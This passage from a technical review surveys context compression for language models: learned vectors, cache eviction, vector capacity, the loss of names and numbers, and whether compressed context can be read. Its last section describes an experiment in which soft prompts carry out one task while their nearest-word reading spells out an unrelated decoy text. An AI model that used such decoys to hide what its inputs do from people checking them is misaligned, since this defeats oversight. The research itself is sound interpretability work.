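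A more promising approach is to adjust the amount of compression to each text. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to choose whether a text gets 1, 10 or 34 vectors for every 510 tokens. Compared with always using 34, this halved the size of the cache and made generation 47 percent faster, while the F1 score fell by no more than 0.7 points. They did not include uncompressed text in the speed test, so it only compares degrees of compression.

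### Why evicting cache entries does not shorten prefill

Evicting entries can in principle make a cache as small as learned vectors do, but the model has to compute the entries before a system can choose which to keep. The key and value of a token in layer 20 depend on what the 19 layers below computed for that token and the ones before it, so the model has to run the whole text through its layers to fill the cache. Most methods then use attention scores or similar signals to decide which entries to discard. Discarding them is quick, but it happens after most of the computation is done. In the example above, a method that keeps one entry in sixteen would still need all 1,791 trillion operations and, at its peak, the full 9.66 GB.

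Some methods take even longer than an ordinary prefill. KVzip has the model repeat the text and keeps the entries that receive the most attention during the repetition. According to Li and colleagues, this can require passes two to three times as long as the original input. KVzip also keeps different positions in different heads, whereas common serving programs are built to store the same positions in every head. Implementations therefore often leave the unwanted entries in memory and ignore them, which saves nothing. On an H200, most of the cache-compression methods that Li and colleagues tested ran out of memory at 512,000 tokens. The attention-matching method of Zweiger and colleagues failed at that length because it became numerically unstable.

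On accuracy, the comparison is much closer. The scores below are for a compression ratio of 16, and all methods use the same 4-billion-parameter model as their starting point:

| | RULER, 4,000 tokens | LongBench, English | LongHealth5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 94.5 | 45.3 | 76.75 |
| Latent Context Language Model | 77.0 | 38.3 | 66.25 |
| KVzip | 62.7 | 25.9 | 67.00 |
| Attention matching, slower version | 69.2 | 40.3 | 72.75 |
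| SnapKV, given the question | 20.5 | 38.5 | 76.25 |

Attention matching computes a smaller set of keys and values that produces nearly the same attention outputs as the full cache, rather than only discarding entries. SnapKV keeps the entries that matter for a given question. This works very well on LongHealth5, but the resulting cache may be of little use for the next question.

Learned vectors clearly lead only on RULER, and they lose that lead at a compression ratio of 4, where KVzip scored 94.4 and the learned vectors 93.4. If many people will ask about the same document and the first prefill can run in advance, compressing the cache may well be the better choice. Learned vectors are more useful when the text is new and the user is waiting, or when the full cache would not fit into memory.

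### Compressing a model's own reasoning

A model's context also fills up with text the model has written. Models that reason at length can produce thousands of tokens before they answer. An encoder can compress this text too. Li and colleagues tested this on MATH, a set of mathematical problems, using the system trained for a ratio of 16.

The problem stays in the context as ordinary text. Once the model has written 768 tokens of its solution, the encoder replaces the oldest 512 with 32 vectors. The solution then occupies 288 positions, 32 for the vectors and 256 for the latest tokens. Every time the model writes another 512 tokens, the encoder replaces the next-oldest 512 with 32 more vectors, until the model finishes.

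The model solved 90.52 percent of all 5,000 test problems with this procedure and 92.46 percent with its full reasoning in context. The average cache length fell 3.1-fold. This is much less than 16-fold because the problem and at least 256 recent tokens always remain as text, and because solutions of fewer than 768 tokens are never compressed. Compression shortens long solutions the most. With the full context, the longest reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, while no compressed solution took up more than 4,135 positions.

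The share of wrong answers rose from 7.54 to 9.48 percent, an increase of about a quarter, or 97 problems. Li and colleagues call this result nearly lossless, which is fair as a description of the share of problems solved. The length figures count cache positions, not bytes or seconds, so they don't measure how much faster the model became. Every compression also requires another pass through the encoder.

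The result may not carry over to other kinds of long work. The model had already been trained on something very similar, since its training data included 2.7 million examples with compressed stretches of reasoning. Later steps in a mathematical solution also tend to restate the results they depend on, but a coding agent may need the exact name of a file it opened hours earlier. Li and colleagues leave the compression of tool outputs and of an agent's longer history to future work.

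### What training costs, and when it pays off

All these savings come after the expense of training the compressor. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token. With the token counts for Latent Context Language Models, this gives:

6 × (0.6 billion × 195 billion + 4.0 billion × 201 billion) ≈ 5.5 × 10²¹ operations

Compressing one text of 65,536 tokens saves 1,667 trillion operations of prefill, so compressing about 3.3 million such texts saves as much computation as the training used. For texts of 4,096 tokens, it takes about 180 million. These figures are rough because they leave out the attention term in training, count some parameters that stayed fixed in the early stages, and ignore what compression saves during generation. A large commercial service might process 3.3 million long texts fairly soon, but a company with a few thousand documents never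 would, so to save computation overall it would have to use a compressor that someone else had trained.

Li and colleagues trained a separate system for each of their three compression ratios. Zhao and colleagues trained one compressor for several ratios, as Feldman and Artzi had. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of vectors from one example to the next during the final round of training, and their compressor stayed within 1.3 F1 points of compressors trained for a single ratio. Their experiments were far smaller and used eight H800 processors, while Li and colleagues used 128 processors for each full-size system.

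Changing the answering model means repeating much of the computation. The vectors only work with the model that learned to use them, so a company that moves to a newer model has to retrain the compressor or, with a design like ARC-Encoder, at least train a new adapter. It also has to compress its stored documents again. This takes little computation but requires the original texts, so a company that expects to change models has to keep them.

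With a small encoder, compression saves most of the prefill computation the first time a text is used, and reusing the vectors adds to the saving. The 4,096 vectors in the example take up 21 MB on disk, since each is a single list of 2,560 numbers. The answering model can process them later with 38 trillion operations, about a 47th of what the full text would need. When the encoder is as large as the answering model and the text is short, most of the saving comes from the second use onwards.

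Cartridges need separate training for each body of text, so they save computation only if the same text is used many times. The half hour of training on eight H100 processors comes to four processor-hours. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that a server handling many users with different documents can then generate 26.4 times as many tokens per second as it could with the full texts in context. At that rate, work that would have taken 4.2 processor-hours takes less than ten minutes, which saves about as much processor time as the training used. If each answer would otherwise have occupied a processor for five seconds, reaching that point takes about 3,000 questions about the same text. This estimate assumes a server busy enough to use the extra capacity.

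## How much a learned vector can hold, and what gets lost

At a compression ratio of 16, Latent Context Language Models answered fewer of the LongHealth5 questions correctly than the original model did with the full text. The extra mistakes may occur because the vectors are too small to hold the text, because the compressor left out the needed fact, or because the answering model can't use a fact that the vectors do contain. Each problem would need a different fix, and a wrong answer doesn't show which one caused it.

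### Capacity

Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes log₂ 150,000, or about 17 bits. The answering model in Li and colleagues' system receives vectors of 2,560 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one vector contains 40,960 bits. That sets an upper limit on how many tokens it could stand for:

tokens per vector ≤ numbers per vector × bits per number / log₂(vocabulary size) = 40,960 / 17.2 ≈ 2,380

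At a compression ratio of 16, each vector replaces 16 tokens. Those tokens need at most 275 bits, less than 1 percent of the vector's 40,960 bits. But the answering model can't use the vector's full capacity, because it can't tell apart every possible setting of those bits. For example, changing the last bit of one number in the vector would hardly affect the model's predictions.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text real models can reproduce from one vector. They put a vector of random numbers in front of a text, kept the model's parameters fixed, and adjusted the vector up to 5,000 times so that the model would predict the text. Soft prompts are trained the same way, except that here the goal is to reproduce one particular text. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector was enough to reproduce book excerpts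 of 1,568 tokens.

To meet the criterion, the model had to predict 99 percent of the tokens correctly, which allows about 15 errors in 1,568. It always received the correct earlier tokens, so an error could not affect later predictions.

Some of those tokens are easy to guess for any model that has learned English. For sequences of random words, the limit fell to 792 tokens. It stayed at 1,568 for fan fiction published after October 2024, so the model can't simply have remembered the books from its training. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how much uncertainty the vector removes:

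C = H(text) − H(text | vector)

H is the number of bits the model needs to encode the whole text. A token that the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Measured in bits, the model's limit is nearly the same for the three kinds of text, at about 4,900 for books, 4,800 for fan fiction and 4,500 for random words. One vector can reproduce a text that needs fewer bits than the limit, and any excess remains as uncertainty about the text. How much of a vector's capacity a text uses therefore depends on how unpredictable the text is, and length matters only because longer texts usually contain more that the model can't predict.

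These 4,900 bits are about 7 percent of the 65,536 bits in one of Llama-3.1-8B's vectors. The fraction depends heavily on the model. Llama-3.2-1B and the older Pythia-1.4B both use vectors of 2,048 numbers, but one vector could hold 512 tokens for Llama-3.2-1B and only 160 for Pythia-1.4B. Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and with 16 of them Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens.

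Llama-3.2-3B, the tested model closest in size to Li and colleagues' answering model, had a measured limit of about 3,300 bits. This is twelve times what 16 tokens can require, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the errors at a ratio of 16.

The experiment by Kuratov and colleagues shows that good vectors exist, but a network may be unable to learn how to find them. The result is therefore not evidence that compressors could soon work at ratios of 1,000 or more. The researchers searched for each vector separately, which took 10 to 20 minutes on an A100 processor for the larger models and longer texts. During the search, the program could check thousands of times how well the model predicted that exact text, and correct the vector accordingly. A compressor has to produce the vector in one pass, without this feedback, using the same parameters for every text.

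There is some evidence that it would be hard to train a network to produce these vectors. When Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search for the same 64-token text from different random starting points, they got very different vectors, often no more alike than vectors for two different texts. Points on the line between two successful vectors gave errors. A network tends to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, so it may be hard to train one when the good vectors for even a single text are this scattered. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that the scatter would also make it harder for a model to extract particular facts from the vectors. They tested only reproduction, and early versions of ARC-Encoder showed that a model can reproduce a text from its vectors and still be unable to answer questions about it.

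Learned vectors take up fewer positions in the answering model's context than the text they replace, which lowers the cost of running the model, but they don't save storage space. One vector for Llama-3.1-8B takes up 8,192 bytes, somewhat more than the 1,568 tokens of plain text it can reproduce.

### What trained compressors keep

Compressors that work in one pass retain far less. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3 billion tokens with several versions of the gist-token method. Each version splits a long text into segments and compresses them one after another. The versions place the gist tokens either all at the end of a segment, as in AutoCompressors, or evenly through it, and they keep either the gist tokens' last-layer outputs or their keys and values.

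Spreading the gist tokens out and keeping their keys and values worked best. The scores below compare this version with an uncompressed model that received the same further training:

| Task | Full text | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with retrieved passages | 61.7 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 55.4 |
| Questions about long documents | 42.3 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| Sorting documents by relevance | 38.5 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
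| Exact recall from synthetic texts | 91.0 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 13.8 |

The exact-recall score falls by more than half even at a ratio of 4, so an evaluation that included only the first two tasks would understate the harm from compression. With all gist tokens at the end of the segment, the average over seven kinds of task was about 30 at every ratio, against 54.7 for the uncompressed model. Using four times as many gist tokens made almost no difference, so the model evidently hadn't learned to store more information in the extra tokens.

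Deng and colleagues trained a separate decoder to recover the original tokens from the gist tokens of the best version. A decoder with 8 billion parameters recovered 77 percent of the tokens at a compression ratio of 4, 40 percent at 8, 19 percent at 16 and 10 percent at 32. Multiplying each percentage by its ratio gives about three tokens per gist token, so a gist token seems to retain the exact wording of roughly three tokens, however many it stands for. But Kuratov and colleagues found vectors for the same family of models that hold hundreds of tokens.

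Three tokens is a lower bound, because a better decoder might recover more. Deng and colleagues trained their decoder for only 2,000 steps, and a much weaker single-layer decoder got 54 percent at a ratio of 4.

They also describe three ways in which the compressed model fails.

Deng and colleagues call the first problem "lost by the boundary". A compressed model predicts less well at the beginning of a segment than later on, whereas an uncompressed model does about equally well throughout. The researchers tested how this affects answers by cutting the context to different lengths. When the length was a multiple of 2,048 tokens, the model had to begin its answer at or near a segment boundary, with practically everything before it compressed. It then averaged 31 to 32 on three tests of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 46 to 48 at the lengths in between. Three tasks with longer contexts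 showed a similar drop, from 44–48 to 31–34.

"Lost if surprise" means that, with few gist tokens, the model tends to drop details that don't fit the surrounding text. This agrees with the capacity measurements, in which surprising tokens use the most capacity. Training may make this worse, because an odd detail that rarely matters for later predictions contributes little to the average loss.

In the failure called "lost along the way", the model starts to recall something correctly, then makes a mistake partway through. Deng and colleagues tested this with strings of digits. The compressed model got the first 8 digits right 77 percent of the time, the first 16 53 percent of the time, and the first 32 38 percent of the time. Uncompressed models were equally accurate at all three lengths. The decline roughly matches a 3 percent chance of error per digit, which would give 61 percent for 16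 digits and 38 percent for 32. This error rate would corrupt most long serial numbers or file hashes, though it would be harmless in a summary of a novel.

Deng and colleagues reduced these failures with two changes to training. One adds a reconstruction loss with a deliberately weak decoder, so that the gist tokens have to store the original tokens in an easily recoverable form. The other gives more weight to tokens that the model can predict only by using the compressed context. Each improved the results, and using both worked best.

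### Names and numbers

The losses are more severe when a whole passage becomes one vector. A system called xRAG does this with passages found by a search program. The search program already stores an embedding of each passage, a single vector that it uses to find passages on similar topics. A small network called the projector, the only part that needs training, converts this embedding into one input vector for the answering model.

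Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, asked the answering model, Mistral-7B, to write out the passage encoded in such a vector. For passages of one to ten sentences from outside xRAG's training data, the output contained 28 percent of the original's named entities, such as people, dates and quantities. The model usually got the general topic right but invented details.

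Common scores can hide this loss. When the model summarised scientific papers from a single vector, a standard measure of similarity to reference summaries fell only from 0.834 to 0.803. A second measure, in which another language model checked each claim in the summary against the paper, fell from 0.97 to 0.39. The summaries still resembled summaries of the right paper, but the paper did not support many of their claims. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, the model answered 66 percent of questions correctly with the full text, 30 percent with the vector and 28 percent with no documents.

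One reason may be that the embeddings come from a network trained to judge whether texts are about similar things, which requires little knowledge of exact dates or amounts. Łajewska and colleagues also found that a good part of the loss came from how the projector was trained. Its original training used mostly passages of several sentences, with one vector for each passage. They retrained it first on single sentences and then on passages with one vector per sentence. When they compressed passages sentence by sentence, using vectors no larger than before, the share of entities the model could recover rose from 13 to 50 percent, and the share of numbers from 9 to 50 percent.

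The recovered details only sometimes led to better answers. On a version of HotpotQA that included only the relevant paragraphs, the retrained system, with one vector per sentence, scored 46 percent, compared with 38 percent for the original system, with one vector for everything. When irrelevant documents were mixed in, the retrained system did no better than the original.

### Why compressors miss so much

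In *Fix the Structural Bottleneck*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to how compressors like ICAE collect information. Each memory token computes its attention weights over the text independently of the others, so several can attend to the same few words while other parts of the text get hardly any attention. Ye and colleagues found this happening in ICAE, where different memory tokens had highly correlated attention patterns.

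Information also becomes harder to recover as it moves through the layers. ICAE passes on only the last layer's output, which in a language model mostly holds information for predicting the next token. Ye and colleagues trained a separate small compressor on each layer's output and found that the one trained on the last layer led to the worst answers.

Their own system, ComprExIT, leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. For each token of the text, it takes a learned mixture of the outputs of all layers. It then distributes these mixtures among the K vectors under two conditions:

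Σₖ Πₜₖ = ρₜ for every token t

Σₜ Πₜₖ = 1/K for every vector k

Here Πₜₖ is the amount that token t contributes to vector k, and ρₜ is the token's learned importance, with all the ρₜ adding up to one. Since each token can contribute only a limited amount and each vector must receive the same total, the vectors can't all draw on the same few tokens. Among the distributions that meet both conditions, the system looks for the one that best matches tokens to vectors with similar content. The averaging in Latent Context Language Models also avoids overlap, but more crudely, by giving each block of 16 tokens its own vector.

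Llama-3.2-1B averaged an F1 score of 66.6 on six question-answering datasets when ComprExIT compressed contexts of up to 512 tokens by a factor of 4. It averaged 56.2 with ICAE trained on the same data, and 66.7 with the full text and a trained soft prompt. ComprExIT's score fell by 4.6 points when ordinary attention over a local window replaced the coordinated distribution, and by 17.2 points when only the last layer was used.

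The answers could also be better because the vectors suit this particular answering model, not because they contain more information. Ye and colleagues therefore froze the compressors they had trained for Llama-3.2-3B and trained a small new decoder from scratch to reconstruct the text from each compressor's vectors. Their results convert to a perplexity (the number of equally likely options per token) of 73 for ICAE, 65 for 500xCompressor and 1.9 for ComprExIT. A small decoder may fail to find information that a large model could use, so ICAE's vectors could contain more than its perplexity suggests.

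The same vectors led to much smaller differences in answers. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 65.9 with ICAE's vectors, 72.9 with ComprExIT's and 73.4 with the full text. Most of these questions have short answers, which the model can apparently still find after a compressor has lost most of the exact wording.

### What the answering model gets out of the vectors

Even a good score leaves open whether the answering model uses what the compressor stored. An obvious check is to replace the vectors with zeros and see whether the answers get worse. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compressed Memory*, show that this check is easy to misread, and compare it with two others. If S is a score for which higher is better, then:

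dependence = S(with vectors) − S(vectors set to zero)

utility = S(with vectors) − S(separate model trained without them)

content benefit = S(with vectors) − S(same design trained with one constant input for all texts)

A model can depend heavily on vectors that are useless, because a model that has always received some input in these positions may do badly when that input is removed. Oh and colleagues tested nine systems, including ICAE, xRAG and two methods that evict cache entries, on generated stories in which the model had to recall something stated earlier. All nine did worse when their compressed context was set to zero. Yet four of them, including xRAG and both eviction methods, did worse with their compressed context intact than a comparison model trained to use only the recent text. ICAE did much better than its comparison model on the stories but worse on book text, where setting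 its vectors to zero even improved the predictions. These results don't rank the designs, because Oh and colleagues adapted each system differently. The four systems that did worse than the comparison model also did badly at the task itself, and systems that work well may not show the same mismatch between dependence and usefulness.

Content benefit is the most important measure of whether a vector carries information about its text. Oh and colleagues trained two copies of xRAG's projector for questions about scientific papers. One received embeddings of the relevant passages, and the other received the same constant input every time, which carried no information about any particular paper. The first reached an F1 score of 20.0 and the second 12.5. Both fell to 6.8 when the vector was set to zero. A vector containing no facts from the paper can therefore provide 5.7 of the 13.2 points that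 the first system gained over a zero vector, probably by working like a soft prompt that shows the model what kind of answer to give. The rest of the gain is the content benefit, which depends on what the passages say.

The released version of xRAG shows something similar on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions:

| What the model receives besides the question | Outputs containing an accepted answer | F1 |
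|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.0% | 19.4 |
| Vector for a passage that belongs to another question | 56.5% | 24.8 |
| Vector for the retrieved passage | 65.7% | 29.9 |
| Retrieved passage as text | 65.9% | 21.9 |

A vector for the wrong passage raises the F1 score by more than five points without making a correct answer more likely. F1 penalises superfluous words, so the vector probably raises the score by making the model answer more briefly. The single vector also scores much higher on F1 than the full text, although the model gives an accepted answer about equally often with either. The model gets 57 percent right without any passage, so these scores are weaker evidence about compression than they appear.

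Training the answering model can help it use the vectors better, even when the vectors themselves don't change. In another experiment with questions about scientific papers, Oh and colleagues kept the vectors fixed and trained only the answering model, through LoRA. Its F1 score rose from 14.2 to 21.3 when it was given the vector for the right paper, and fell from 10.9 to 7.2 when it was given the vector for a different paper. The model had learned to rely more on the content of the vector, so the vectors must already have held usable information before this training. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues got much better results when they also trained the answering model.

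Another test suggests how little exact content can survive compression. Oh and colleagues took passages from NASA articles in which a word occurs more than once, and replaced that word with a different one of the same length. The text just before the word to be predicted was unchanged, so the model could learn of the replacement only from the compressed part. It predicted the original words correctly 48 percent of the time and the replacements 0.2 percent of the time. Most of the 48 percent must have come from guessing what would normally appear there. The compressor was xRAG with a single vector, which is an extreme case, but other compressors could have the same weakness and still score well on ordinary text, because most of it is predictable.

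### Whether a program can detect a missing fact

If a program could tell from the vectors that a fact was missing, it could give the model the full text instead. Belikova, Rozhevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried this with xRAG. They speak of overflow when the model answers a question correctly with the full text and wrongly with the vector:

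overflow = 1 if correct(text) = 1 and correct(vector) = 0, otherwise 0

Defined this way, overflow includes cases where the vector kept the information but the model failed to use it, as well as cases where the vector lost it, since either can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Belikova and colleagues expected an overfull vector to look like noise, so they first calculated simple statistics, such as whether a few large numbers dominate a vector or all its numbers are of similar size. Using these statistics, a simple classifier could distinguish compressed vectors from those of ordinary tokens almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.95. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

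For overflow, the same statistics were close to guesswork:

| What the detector has to go on | TriviaQA | SQuADv2 | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, predictability and redundancy of the text | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Simple statistics of the vector | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| All the vector's numbers | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| All the vector's numbers and the question | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

A classifier trained on all the numbers in the vector does detect some signal, possibly because some kinds of passage compress badly in general. But it has no information about which fact someone will ask for. A vector for a biography may contain the person's profession but not their year of birth, so whether it is good enough depends on the question. This is why giving the classifier the question as well helps. Running the answering model first and adding its internal activity gave no clear further improvement.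 Belikova and colleagues conclude that the damage occurs during compression, before the answering model starts.

The best detector has an AUC of about 0.72, so it would rank a harmless case above a real loss more than a quarter of the time. Using it to decide when to fall back on the full text might prevent some wrong answers, though Belikova and colleagues warn that its mistakes could create false confidence. All three datasets were also part of xRAG's training data, so the detector may do worse on unfamiliar material. It also needs the question, so it can't check compressed documents for lost facts before someone asks about them.

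## What it means to read stored context, and why learned vectors cannot be read directly

Programs that try to detect lost facts from the vectors are often wrong, and they work best when they are given the question in advance. A person who could read the vectors would not need such a program. But reading can mean several things, and researchers use "interpretable" for all of them. Łajewska and colleagues call prompts shortened by deleting words fully interpretable, because deletion adds nothing to the original text. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard, under which a text interprets a soft prompt only if a person can understand the text and it captures what the prompt does. They test the second condition partly by giving the model the text instead of the vectors and comparing the outputs.

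For stored context, it helps to separate four properties:

- Legible: a person can read the stored context as it stands.
- Recoverable: some procedure can turn the content of the stored context back into text.
- Faithful: a text states what the model in fact uses.
- Checkable: a person can compare the stored context with its source and find what was dropped or changed.

### Three ways to store one sentence

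Suppose a system has to store this sentence from the minutes of a meeting: "The committee will not approve the 40,000-euro budget for the new bridge before March."

A program that deletes half the words in a sentence from a committee's minutes might leave "committee approve 40,000-euro budget new bridge March". Every word is legible, but a reader can't tell whether the committee approved the budget in March or refused to. Anyone who has the minutes can easily check, because the remaining words appear there in the same order and a program can mark the seven that were deleted. Gou points out that pruned text can lose its connection to its source, and recommends storing the original position, source and date with it.

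The pruned text is also exactly what the answering model receives, so in that respect it is faithful. But the model may use the fragments to draw conclusions the source doesn't support. When Łajewska and colleagues checked the claims in summaries of scientific papers, summaries based on pruned text scored 0.62, against 0.97 for those based on the full text. The pruning removed about 95 percent of the words, but every word the model received about a paper came from that paper.

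A language model might instead summarise the minutes as "The committee approved the bridge budget in March." This summary is legible but false, though it can still be faithful. If it has replaced the minutes in the model's context, it is faithful because people can read the same claim the model now works from. If the model works from something else and the summary is only there for people to read, it is unfaithful as well as false. Anyone with the minutes can find the error, but they have to compare meanings because a summary can use different words from its source.

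The third way is a vector from which a decoder reproduces the sentence exactly. Nobody can read the numbers, but a reader can compare the decoded sentence with the minutes and will find no mistake. This comparison shows what the decoder can get out of the vector, but not what the answering model uses when someone asks about the bridge. Early versions of ARC-Encoder could reproduce passages almost perfectly from vectors that were of little use for anything else. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) similarly reports that models do worse on other tasks when they receive vectors optimised by a search to reproduce a text. These vectors attract a large share of the attention in some models, but further tests indicated that this is a symptom of the problem, not its cause.

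| | Legible | Recoverable | Faithful | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned prompt | Word by word | Already text, but the deleted words are gone | It is the model's actual input | Yes, word by word |
| False summary | Yes | Already text, but the true statement is gone | Only if the model works from it | Yes, by comparing meanings |
| Vector with an exact decoder | No | Yes | The decoded text need not be | Only through the decoder |

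### The source and what is left of it

A person who wants to know what is in a model's context may be asking to read the source text or to read what the model has kept of it, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a hospital compresses a patient's record into vectors and keeps the original on file. A doctor could find an allergy in the file even though the vectors the model uses to answer questions contain no trace of it.

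Gou makes a related distinction between information the model is currently using in its computation and information a system only stores. The record on file can't influence an answer until the system retrieves it and puts it into the context. By reading the record, the doctor can find out that an answer is wrong, but not whether the compressor lost the allergy or the answering model failed to use it.

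To find out what a vector stores, someone has to generate text from it and compare that text with the source. Łajewska and colleagues tried this with single xRAG vectors and recovered only about a quarter of the named entities. The share was no higher for passages from xRAG's own training data, so unfamiliar material doesn't explain the loss. The vectors may still contain information that the model did not reproduce.

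Without the source text, even a perfect reading of the vectors would show only what they retain, not what was lost. When compaction deletes the earlier part of a session, it also deletes the only text anyone could check the replacement against. Encryption can also make stored context unreadable, but it has a key that restores the text, which learned vectors lack.

### Training does not reward a match with words

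*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) describes learned vectors as stored context that has left the model's vocabulary. Ordinary training does not bring the vectors back to words, because the loss measures only the answering model's predictions. Kuratov and colleagues found that many different vectors can lead to nearly the same predictions. Among these, the loss does not favor the vector closest to a word.

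Optimising a prompt for the model's output doesn't make the prompt readable, even when the search is restricted to real words. Patel and colleagues searched for five-token prompts that would make a small model, DistilGPT2, classify film reviews as positive or negative. With the prompt "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", the model classified 81 percent of reviews correctly. They then added a reward for prompts to which a larger model assigned high probability, and got "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". A person can read each word, but neither prompt describes the task. They conclude that training has to reward readability explicitly. Their own reward evidently measured readability poorly, and their models were small even for 2025.

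Reconstruction training connects the vectors to words, since the answering model has to output the original text, but the connection holds only on average, and a few wrong words hardly affect the average. *When Less is More* (2026) examines compressors with 0.6 billion to 90 billion parameters, trained on reconstruction and continuation. Larger compressors reached a lower training loss. To test whether they also preserved facts better, the researchers compressed texts containing deliberate falsehoods, such as that Einstein was born in France, and asked about the altered facts. They also asked about relations, such as whether the doctor had called the nurse or the nurse had called the doctor.

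At a compression ratio of 4, the results for two compressors from the Qwen3 family were:

| Compressor | Word overlap of reconstruction with source (BLEU, 0 to 1) | Altered facts answered correctly | Relations answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.94 | 84% | 83% |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.97 | 74% | 69% |

The larger compressor reproduced more of the wording but got more of the facts wrong. In one example, a white strawberry in the source became a red one in the reconstruction. A person reading the reconstruction would find nothing odd about this, because strawberries are usually red. The scores for wording and factual accuracy come from partly different texts, but they show that a compressor can improve at what training rewards while the text decoded from its vectors becomes less trustworthy.

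### Content is spread out

Vectors might still be legible if each number stood for one thing, for instance if the 300th number gave the date. *When Less is More* offers some evidence against this. It measures how many directions in the vector space a compressor uses, by a quantity called effective rank:

effective rank = exp( − Σᵢ pᵢ · log pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the share of direction i in the overall size of a large set of vectors, and the shares add up to one. The effective rank is 1 if all the vectors lie along a single direction, and 100 if they use 100 directions equally. Larger compressors spread their content over more directions. Removing the weakest directions made the reconstructions more accurate, but removing many of them destroyed content from the source. The measure describes vectors for many texts together, so it can't show how a compressor stores a single fact, and some facts may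 well have their own direction.

Information from one part of the text can also be spread across several vectors. Ye and colleagues showed that different memory slots in ICAE draw on much the same parts of the text, so a person can't match each slot to one sentence. In Latent Context Language Models, the 40th vector of a window averages the encoder's outputs for tokens 625 to 640. Each of those outputs can include information from anything earlier in the window, so a vector's position is only a rough guide to its content.

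How far content spreads depends partly on the compressor's design. *Cognitive Chunking for Soft Prompts* (2026) describes a compressor that uses a block-wise attention mask to tie memory slots to particular stretches of text. Its slots differed more from each other, and each resembled a particular region of the original. An engineer could use this resemblance to trace a slot to its passage, but not to learn what the slot retains from it.

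### The same code can stand for different things

A dictionary of vectors would be possible if the same vector always meant the same thing. But continuous vectors almost never repeat exactly, so the dictionary would have no recurring entries to define. Compressors that use a fixed set of codes are more likely to allow one.

In *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) added about 8,000 new entries, called Z-tokens, to the vocabulary of a Qwen3 model. One version of the model translates a text into a shorter sequence of Z-tokens, and another translates the sequence back. Each Z-token has a single fixed embedding, like a word.

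The codes nevertheless have no fixed translation. The same Z-token can lead to different words in different contexts, and the same sentence can become several sequences that all decode to roughly the same meaning. Sentences with similar meanings do sometimes share codes. A sentence about a government's economic reforms in a financial crisis shared two codes with a differently worded sentence about officials restructuring finances in a debt emergency, and a sentence about climate change and farming shared two with its passive version.

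To measure this regularity, Li, Wang and colleagues took the text around every occurrence of a code and calculated how similar in meaning these passages were. The average similarity was 0.75, with a spread of 0.11 between codes. It is hard to say how regular this makes the codes, because they give no figure for randomly chosen passages, and the language models used for such comparisons can give even unrelated texts fairly high similarity scores. Li, Wang and colleagues do not claim that a Z-token has a constant meaning of its own.

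Ordinary words also depend on context, as in the example of the two cranes on the construction site. But "crane" has a few established senses, which English speakers learned from one another. The Z-tokens get their senses from one training run, and the decoder picks one using the whole code sequence and the text it has already produced. To read the codes by eye, a person would have to reproduce that process.

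### The meaning depends on the answering model

Learned vectors also have no meaning apart from the model that receives them. A vector made for Qwen3-4B has 2,560 numbers, so it can't enter the layers of Llama-3-70B, which need 8,192. Even when the lengths match, another model's layers perform different calculations on the same numbers.

Changing a single model can have a similar effect. Oh and colleagues got better answers from unchanged vectors by training only the answering model. A dictionary of vectors would therefore apply only to one compressor and one version of one answering model, and training either further could make the dictionary wrong.

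### Reading a vector as the nearest word

Despite these obstacles, there is an obvious way to try. Learned context vectors and soft prompts often take the place of token embeddings, so a program can look up which token's embedding is most similar to each vector and print that token. If pₗ is the vector at position l and eᵥ the embedding of token v, the reading is:

word at position l = the token v for which pₗ · eᵥ is largest

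Replacing each vector with its nearest token can't give a full reading of a compressed document. At a compression ratio of 16, it produces one token for every 16 in the source, and measurements by Kuratov and colleagues show that a single token conveys only a tiny part of what a vector can hold. For soft prompts, Patel and colleagues report that the nearest words are gibberish, and that a model given those words instead of the vectors loses everything it had gained from the prompt.

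Even when a learned vector does yield a sensible reading, that reading may reveal nothing about what the vector does. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts to perform one task while the words nearest to the prompts' vectors spelled out a text about something else.

The experiments used GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, which stayed fixed throughout. The five tasks were sorting film reviews into two classes, grading them on a five-point scale, sorting news by topic, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and identifying what type of answer a question calls for. The decoys were 62 texts unrelated to these tasks, made up of 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection.

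For every combination of task and decoy, they started with the embeddings of the decoy's tokens and adjusted them for 2,000 steps to minimise:

loss = task loss + γ · ‖p − e(decoy)‖² / L

Here p is the soft prompt, e(decoy) the embeddings of the decoy text, and L the number of vectors. The second term penalises the prompt for moving away from the decoy, and γ, usually 0.01, sets the size of the penalty. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length without the penalty. They repeated everything with three random seeds and averaged the results:

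| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Overlap of the reading with the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
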